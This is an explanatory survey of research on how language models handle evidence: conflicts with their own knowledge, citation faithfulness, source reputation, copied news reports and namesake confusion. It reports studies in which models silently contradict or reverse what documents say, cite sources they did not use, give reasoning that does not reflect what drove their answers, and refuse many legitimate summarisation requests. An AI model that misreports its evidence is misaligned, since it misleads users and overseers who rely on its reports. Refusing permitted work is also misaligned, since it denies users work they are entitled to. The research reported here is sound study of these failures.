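An agent that knows some biology might be right to ignore the reversed data. PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells, so if one file shows PAX7 in its place, someone has probably mislabelled two columns, and a good biologist would keep PECAM1. The question is also about which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and editing a file can't change what the original researchers used.

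An agent that distrusts the data should still tell the user that its answer contradicts them. Sonnet 5 did this when Zhang and Li changed the data so that RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, appeared active in the cone cells instead. It reported the measurements, concluded that the column looked mislabelled, and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". But most runs that kept the official answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Distrust also doesn't explain all of these runs, because the agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%).

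Users could have found some warning in another field of the output, where each agent had to state how far the data supported its answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the official answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal.

Evidence-grounded accuracy scores an agent the same whether it disagrees with the data openly or silently. The difference matters a lot to the user, so an evaluation should also record whether the agent disclosed the conflict. Even with disclosure, an agent that questions only the data it disagrees with can't use that data to correct its mistakes. Zhang and Li found that agents distrusted exactly the measurements that contradicted the expected answer.

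Summarising a document is a cleaner test of disclosure, because doubts about a source don't justify misreporting what it says. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with models' beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. A summary passed if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 99% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones.

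Models failed in different ways when the conflicting claim was unsafe or socially sensitive. Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents, which a user would notice, and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 6.2% before a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and in 46.9% after it. Asking models to reason first didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate on conflicting documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3% when it was asked to do so.

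### Documents that contradict what a model knows

In other experiments, models seem far too willing to follow a document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before a question, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered and then saw the sentence introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Telling models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect, cutting the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

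Earlier studies had also disagreed. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, but in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed a contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the false text. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name inside an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent new passages. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments didn't vary the quality of the text.

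The same idea may help explain why Zhang and Li's agents were less responsive to changed evidence. Their files don't contain the answer itself, so the agent has to calculate it, and everything else in the file still fits what the agent learned in training.

Following a document is a mistake if the document is wrong. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models news-style passages that contained either the right answer or a planted false one. The basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge. A second prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, and then to answer from the passage or abstain. That sounds safer, but on events from before the models' training cutoffs it made them adopt far more false answers:

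| Model | False answers adopted, basic prompt | False answers adopted, "check" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained. The same instruction therefore made the model accept false passages and reject true ones.

Lai and Huang separated the two parts of the prompt on 902 questions about later events. Models adopted more false answers when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and adding the check reduced that number, so the harm came from the priority rule. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the lost answers on the earlier events, and hardly changed accuracy when the passages were true.

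Zhang and Li count following altered evidence as a success, while Lai and Huang count it as an error. Each measure suits its task, because an agent asked to analyse a dataset should report what the dataset shows, whereas someone who asks about a past event wants to know what happened. A user who asks whether Maria Keller has a conviction also wants to know what happened, but the model probably has no reliable memory of her to check a false article against. Her case is closer to the events after the training cutoff, where GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers even under the basic prompt. For claims about private people, the system has to rely on other documents to protect against false articles.

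### Search agents that look for what they already know

An agent that searches the web can also start from memory and look for confirmation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests recent large models for this using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long searches. Without tools, and with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% correctly. When the models could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had found.

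In another condition, the agents could search a fixed library from which the experimenters had removed every document that supported the answer. The average success rate fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no tools.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents depend on what they already know and use search to confirm it. The fall also shows that agents don't simply repeat what they remember, since they often gave up a correct answer when they found no support for it. A system that should make only grounded claims is right to withhold such an answer, but not to replace it with a wrong one. The library still contained documents chosen to mislead, which could have led agents to wrong answers. The success rate alone doesn't show whether agents more often withheld the correct answer or replaced it with a wrong one.

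*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 366 questions where some had found the key evidence and others hadn't. Agents that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and those that didn't were right 2.2% of the time. The paper infers that agents almost never succeed from memory. This result need not contradict the idea that agents rely on memory, because the 2.2%, like the 6.2%, comes from agents whose searches failed. Some may have known the answer before they started and dropped it while searching.

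Researchers can prevent a model from answering from memory by asking about things that happened after its training. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets.

Some systems usually decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, took 50 questions that each depended on a single paper and removed that paper. The three models tested then declined to answer between 80% and 89% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The questions were specialised, so the models were less likely to know the answers from training, and the models were free to decline.

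The results are less reassuring for agents that take actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases, each with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in about half of the cases (46.5% to 53.5%). In nearly all of the episodes where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have returned the record, although it may not have noticed that the record was missing before it acted.

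### Four versions of one question

*EviScope*, the benchmark by Deswal, brings several of these changes together. It takes 40 questions about Wikipedia articles and gives each one four sets of documents. One question asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake:

| Version | Documents | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A passage gives the year as 2008 | Answer 2008 and cite the passage |
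| Noisy | The same passage among unrelated ones, such as one on *To Kill a Mockingbird* | Answer 2008 and cite the passage |
| Insufficient | Only the unrelated passages | Abstain |
| Conflicting | One passage gives 2008 and another gives 2010 | Report the conflict |

The main score is the share of questions for which a model gets all four versions right. Deswal compared an ordinary prompt with a "gate" prompt, which required the model to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before responding.

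| Model | All four right, ordinary prompt | All four right, gate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 87.5% |

Qwen's accuracy on answerable questions was 73.8% under both prompts, so a test that scored only those questions would have missed its sharp drop on the others. With the gate prompt, Qwen usually labelled missing evidence as conflicting evidence. Llama, by contrast, answered 77.5% of the conflicting cases as if there were no conflict. As in Lai and Huang's experiment, a more careful-sounding instruction made some models worse.

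Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better, but still answered two of the 40 conflicting cases (5%) without mentioning the conflict. The sample is small, and the test requires a model to flag every conflict, even though a good researcher could often resolve one by checking which source is more recent or authoritative.

Models can also react to edits that shouldn't matter, so a good test has to include such edits. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent trained on how its decisions affect the outcome kept the right answer in 92% of cases when the evidence was only reworded, and responded correctly in 69% of cases when an edit changed what the evidence supported.

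### Planting words to move a citation

In the planting test, experimenters copy a few words from a model's answer into a passage the model didn't use, run the model again, and see whether the citation moves to that passage. The passage that supports the answer stays in place, so a citation that reflected the source shouldn't move.

Wallat and colleagues devised the test to look for post-rationalization, in which a model writes an answer first and then finds a passage to cite for it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations. When they planted the words in a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, it cited that passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages that the answer already cited for something else, and 12% for random passages.

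These rates lack a control. To know how many of the citations the planted words caused, an experimenter also has to know how often the model would have cited the passage without them. Khan and Bhuyan added the missing comparison:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term is zero for a relevant but uncited passage, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that runs without randomness then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for that statement. Khan and Bhuyan's base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases on four datasets. The 14.0% and 14.8% rates, about one cited sentence in seven, are from two of the three datasets based on Wikipedia.

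The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without planting, the rate was 100% because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the answer cited, so the high rate after planting was an artefact of that selection. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage without this control, so it is hard to interpret.

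Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding final answers that matched a reference.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
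| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The lack of clear improvement is unsurprising, because the rewards didn't depend on citations. An agent that gave the right answer received the same reward whether it cited the right passage or the wrong one.

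All four models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Command R+, and Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own search so that every model got the same passages. Their results may not carry over to current commercial assistants.

It is also not entirely clear what a moved citation means. Once the words are in the passage, citing it is defensible for a model told to answer only from the passages. The citation can also move even if the answer didn't come from memory. After four words were planted in a plot summary, the model cited it for Heath Ledger's role, but it may well have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and attached the wrong citation number. The test does show that a citation can depend on matching words, so finding those words in the cited passage is weak evidence that the answer came from there.

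### Removing one source at a time

Experimenters can also delete each source in turn and see what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) did this for an answer about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model had ten documents, answered correctly and cited only the two it should have. Yet removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and a change in the citations alone counted as an effect.

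*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a larger sample, removing single news articles from the evidence for forecasts 1,303 times. It also reran the original prompts to measure random variation. Changes in the forecast were only weakly correlated with changes in the written reasoning (0.215, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the reasoning is a poor guide to which article mattered.

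*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the problem in legal reasoning, where a model may name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. A model can also invent a citation but reach a verdict that follows the real law.

Deleting sources one at a time can miss evidence that the system uses. Suppose two newspapers carry the same report on Maria Keller's conviction, and the system uses both. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a careless experimenter would conclude that neither mattered. The experimenter also has to remove both reports together, or change the verdict in both.

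### Asking the model where its answer came from

It would be much easier to ask the model whether it used the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the model's reply. They gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a short document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

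A language model stores the results of processing earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. Afendulev and colleagues edited this stored state after the model had answered a question but before it was asked about the answer's source. Removing or replacing the document's part of the state never changed the model's reply about the source. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the state for the question and answer from one run into the other. In every eligible case, the reply matched the run that the state came from. The reply therefore depends on something left over from answering, not just on rereading the document.

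The reply may still be inaccurate. The stored state may record that a document containing the answer was available, rather than that the model used it. When the document says Paris is the capital of France, the models report the document as their source, but they also answer Paris when the document is about snow.

Running a system again on altered documents can show whether its answer would have changed. For the court register, an evaluator can change the verdict in a test copy and ask about Maria Keller again. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it usually shows what a user of the register needs to know. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that only an examination of a model's internal workings can show whether it used the document it cites, which is true when the evaluator has just a single answer.

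## How models weigh the quality of evidence

An AI system that follows its documents still has to decide which to follow when they disagree. A search for Maria Keller might return the court's register, ten news sites carrying the same agency story, and a blog post by a former client. These sources deserve very different weight, for reasons covered by the four components of evidence quality.

| Component | Meaning | How to measure or label it |
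|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the source is right | Check its earlier claims against facts that someone later verified |
| Directness | How few steps lie between the source and the event | Count the steps: none for the register, at least one for a newspaper, more for a blog that quotes the newspaper |
| Independence | Whether the source gathered its information separately | Trace each report to its original record, then count the records |
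| Currency | Whether the content still holds | Record when the event happened, when the source published, and any later correction or retraction |

("Indirectness" in GRADE, as when reviewers use green tea studies to judge matcha, is a different problem.)

### Relevance before quality

Much of the later work builds on Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web paragraphs on both sides. They then showed a model one paragraph for each answer, in both orders, and made it choose yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported.

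Paragraphs that resembled the question won more often for every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or lowered it.

The effect of the added line is a clear flaw, because the line contains no evidence. The models' ignoring the references is easier to defend, because a language model had inserted them on request and any blogger can do the same. The paragraphs also lacked web addresses and dates, so the models had little information for judging the source.

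### Who the source is

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

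The names of real outlets also affect models' judgments. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different outlets to stories with the same content and asked 12 models which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models had strong preferences. Some of these make sense, such as choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Others depend on which form of an outlet's name is used. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. Source labels are also easy to fake, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing confirms the claim.

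A track record is better evidence of reliability than a famous name. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree about which of two states holds. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed. In other versions, they varied the remaining features in the table, which gives the effects in percentage points.

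| Model | Identifies the better record | Swapping the records | Complete or partial identifier | Separate or shared evidence | Time of the event | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
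| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

When there are only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information. If nothing else favours either answer, a model should follow the source with the better track record, and swapping the sources' track records should reverse its choice. GPT-6 Sol followed the better source and reversed its choices after the swap. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record but made the same choices after the swap.

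The fourth column, the "partial" version, is the most relevant to Maria Keller. This version omits part of the identifier, much as "M. Keller" lacks a first name. None of the six models moved by more than 12 points. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, so the size of the effect can't be scored as right or wrong, but it suggests that a missing first name may do little to reduce the weight models give a report.

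Better instructions can help. Restating the track records just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Listing the facts in a structured record, with a rule for weighing them, raised it to 64.4 points. The records had little effect on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, under any of the instructions.

### Ten copies of one report

Ten pages that repeat one report count as one piece of evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and newspapers are right 65% of the time. One report raises its probability to 65%. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so ten independent reports would raise them to about 488 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If nine of the ten are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65%.

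Many cases lie in between, such as three journalists who each interviewed the same court clerk. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance:

effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. Ten sources count as ten independent sources if ρ is 0, as one if ρ is 1, and as about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5.

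Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication.

They then tested whether copies sway language models. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they had almost no evidence except the reports in the prompt. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted. The "one-source note" told the model that all the reports were reprints of the same agency story.

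| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with one-source note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nothing, not even the true claims about invented people. Counting the copies as one source would have returned it to the 64% it accepted from a single report, so it apparently treated the note as a warning instead.

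Repetition can also overturn a preference for reliable sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed models one government table and two matching tables from different social media accounts that contradicted it, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 points. Showing one account's table twice had nearly the same effect, a shift of 30 points. But when a single table carried the names of both accounts, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. They responded much more to repeated text than to a second source, though a second source should count for more.

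*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition can outweigh more varied evidence even when the wording changes. Adding AI agents may not help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time after a majority vote, and also after review by a judge that could see the original material.

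### Can a system detect the copies?

Some tested systems can detect copied articles, but only certain kinds of copy. Metales and colleagues' text detector, which compares the five-word sequences in two articles, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites produced by three language models. Even at a 92% detection rate, there is a 57% chance that at least one of ten copies goes undetected and looks like a second source.

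Their other detector compares the articles' content. It lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article and calculates the share that are missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, it classifies the later article as a copy. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it identified only 11 of 63 real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who work from an agency story usually add details of their own.

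Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used both detectors to group copied reports, so that a judge saw only one report from each group. With phi4 as the judge, the share of lies accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Neither detector helps when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately.

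It takes less work to tell the model to count each source once, but this assumes that it will apply what it knows about the sources. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. On three medical topics, GPT-5.5 always picked out the paper from an independent trial when asked to, but when asked to weigh the evidence, it always counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration. On two later topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four runs in five to none. Five topics are too few to estimate a general error rate.

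Counting each source once can also discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, with enough information to calculate the exact probability of the right answer. When the three reports from a source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without any special instruction. When told to count each source once, they did so in all 744 cases, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when dependence between the reports was weak and more accurate when it was strong. A system that can't trace where its reports came from risks two mistakes that *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) says have to be balanced. It can count evidence twice by treating a relayed report as a new observation, or discard evidence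 by treating a new observation as a relayed report.

### Dates and retractions

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) put invented publication dates in front of search passages and asked seven models to rank them. Passages with recent dates rose in the rankings, in one case by 95 places, and the average year among the top ten moved forward by up to 4.78 years. The effect was weaker in larger models, but every model showed it.

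Preferring new pages makes sense when facts change, as they do after a successful appeal, but the date that matters is when the event happened. A site can republish an old story with a new publication date. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of an event's time from the effect of its position in the text. GPT-6 Sol followed the time almost perfectly and ignored the position. Qwen3.5-27B shifted by 52 points with the time, but also by 44 points with the order of the text, which has no bearing on the facts.

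A retraction is harder to notice because the text of the paper may look unchanged. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without web access. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly classified the article as not retracted, and when they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles.

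The models answered "not retracted" for nearly every sound article and for more than four in five retracted ones, so that answer is almost no evidence that an article is sound. Their low rate of false alarms offers little reassurance, because a program that always answered "not retracted" would have none. A system that cites research needs to look up each article's status.

### What search products retrieve and repeat

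A search system has to choose a model's sources before the model can weigh them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, the AI Overviews that Google places above its results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lists of sources differed greatly. On average, only 18% of the pages that ordinary search or the AI Overview returned for a query appeared in both.

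The AI products also relied less on well-known sites than ordinary search did. The top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. Both AI products were less likely to cite government and educational institutions, and for questions about politicians, a slightly larger share of their rated news sources had questionable credibility. Less popular sites aren't necessarily less reliable, but using them means the model has to do more to judge the quality of its sources.

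In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that, on topics such as health and money, AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones that ranked equally high in the search results. Most of the difference came from citations to pages outside those results. The comparison depends on software that estimates whether a page is AI-written, and an AI-written page can be correct. The bigger concern is that a system that compares only wording will count a machine's rewrite of a page as a second, independent source.

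A single web page can be enough to get AI models to repeat a false claim. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. According to Futurism, a technology news site, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not accept them as true. The OECD's public database of AI incidents now includes the episode under the title *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

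The test was easy to dismiss as harmless, but it was a hard case because no other page discussed the subject, so nothing contradicted the post. Metales and colleagues similarly gave models a single report about an invented person, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims. When Gizmodo later tried ChatGPT, the chatbot traced the hot dog story to "a single misleading or humorous source". By then it could link to follow-ups about the experiment, which probably helped. A false post about Maria Keller would be unlikely to attract such coverage.

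Models can make this mistake even when other pages contradict the false claim. Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, supported that answer.

### Correct sources with little standing

A system that ranks sources by reputation may reject a little-known source that is right. Suppose ten newspapers carry the same agency story about "M. Keller", and a small law firm's website explains that the defendant was Martin Keller, not its client Maria. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it knows something the newspapers left out. A system that always puts newspapers first would give the correction too little weight. Schuster and colleagues raise the same concern about official accounts,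 which can drown out marginalised people who know better.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that a source's reputation can override an item's merit. Twelve AI agents searched for products, hotels and research papers, and a separate model that couldn't see the sources judged how many of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the agent chose only one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site they tended to prefer and the better item came from one they tended to avoid. When the sites were reversed, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. Relabeling the same item as coming from a preferred site made agents choose it more often.

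That is strong evidence that a low-ranked source can lose despite having the better offer. We can't infer from it how often a true claim loses to a false one, because choosing a hotel is not the same as judging a fact. We can't infer this from Schuster and colleagues' experiment either, because it used invented facts, so neither version was true.

Telling models to disregard the source does not work reliably, and Khan and colleagues' attempts largely failed. Song and colleagues had more success by supplying information missing from an item, which suggests that agents use reputation partly to make up for missing information.

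Requiring a second source excludes more true claims than filtering out copied reports does. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently independent reports accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four-fifths did. It still accepted more than 40% of the copied lies. Showing a judge one report from each group of copies reduced the number of lies it accepted, and lowered the share of true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 percentage points on average. This difference matters for private people because often only one document records what happened to them.

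A source's reputation misleads a model less if the model treats it as a number that other evidence can outweigh. Suppose a government agency is right 90% of the time and an individual witness 60% of the time, and they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to 1.5 in the agency's favour, which gives it an 86% chance of being right. Five independent witnesses against the agency would lower that to 54%, and a sixth would make the witnesses more likely to be right. Sixty copies of one witness's statement should leave it at 86%. A witness with direct knowledge of the case deserves a higher figure than 60%, just as the law firm does if it can produce Martin Keller's date of birth.

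## Attaching facts to the right person or thing

The law firm's correction is useful only if a system can work out which Keller each document is about. Otherwise, it can combine true facts about different people into a false biography. For example, it might find Maria's entry in a directory of accountants and Martin's court record, both under the name "M. Keller". It might then write that M. Keller is an accountant who qualified in 2004, practises in Graz, and in 2021 received a suspended sentence for fraud.

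That answer contains five atomic claims: the occupation, the year of qualification, the city, the conviction and the sentence. A checker that checks them one at a time will find a document about an M. Keller to support each one, even though no accountant in Graz has this conviction.

### Scoring a biography person by person

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports this error in real output. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football. FActScore gives the paragraph 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim on its own. Citation recall has the same weakness.

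Their corrected score, D-FActScore, works in four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Put two claims in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they are about the same individual.
3. For each group, find the real person who fits its claims best.
4. Check every claim in the group against information about that person only.

The score is the share of claims that pass. The table applies it to three answers about M. Keller.

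| Answer | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| One biography that mixes the two people | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| The same five facts, with the accountant and the defendant clearly distinguished | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Only the two facts about the defendant | 2/2 | 2/2 |

In the first answer, all five claims form one group, and the best match is Maria, who fits three of them. The last row shows a limitation of D-FActScore, which measures whether a biography is consistently about one person but not whether that is the person the user meant. An answer about someone else with a perfect score would badly mislead a user who wanted to know about Maria.

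To see how often models mix people up, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous. They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
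| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, but it presented them all as facts about one person. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. Still, the reversal shows that any evaluation that checks claims separately can miss this kind of error.

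The correction also relies on Wikipedia's editors having already separated people who share a name. Each Dick Hanley has his own page, so "check against this person only" is a clear instruction. Newspaper reports about people called M. Keller aren't sorted by person. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that somebody would first have to work out which web pages are about which person.

### Questions about namesakes

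*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests models on this problem with about 36,000 questions. Each question contains an ambiguous name, and the model receives documents about several people, places or things that share it. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

| Type of answer | Example |
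|---|---|
| Complete | Gives both men's full names with their own dates |
| Partial | Gives Felix Grundy's full name and dates, and omits Joseph |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy" served from 1829 to 1838 |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy" served from 1929 to 1930 and again from 1829 to 1838 |
| No answer | Declines |

Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most harmful. Llama 2 7B gave the merged answer in the table, which puts a senator's return to office a century before he first took office.

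GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions when the prompt included two worked examples, about 20 points more than without them. The models struggled mainly to keep the namesakes apart. When they saw only one of the documents, all of them scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on a measure that rewards giving the right answer together with the full name. With documents about several namesakes, the best score was 0.47 without worked examples and 0.65 with them.

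That measure checks for the names and the answers separately, so an output that swapped Felix's and Joseph's dates would get full marks. Lee and colleagues read 600 outputs and found no such swap. But a test of binding should catch swaps, and newer models may make different mistakes.

More recent models do well when they have enough information. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two mentions in historical sources on the Mongol world refer to the same person. The sources are in several languages and scripts, so one ruler can appear under names that look nothing alike. Two people can also share a name, such as "Oghul Qaimish". The models answered 108 questions twice, first from the names alone and then with a description of each person from the source.

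| Model | Correct from names alone | Correct with sourced descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 99% |
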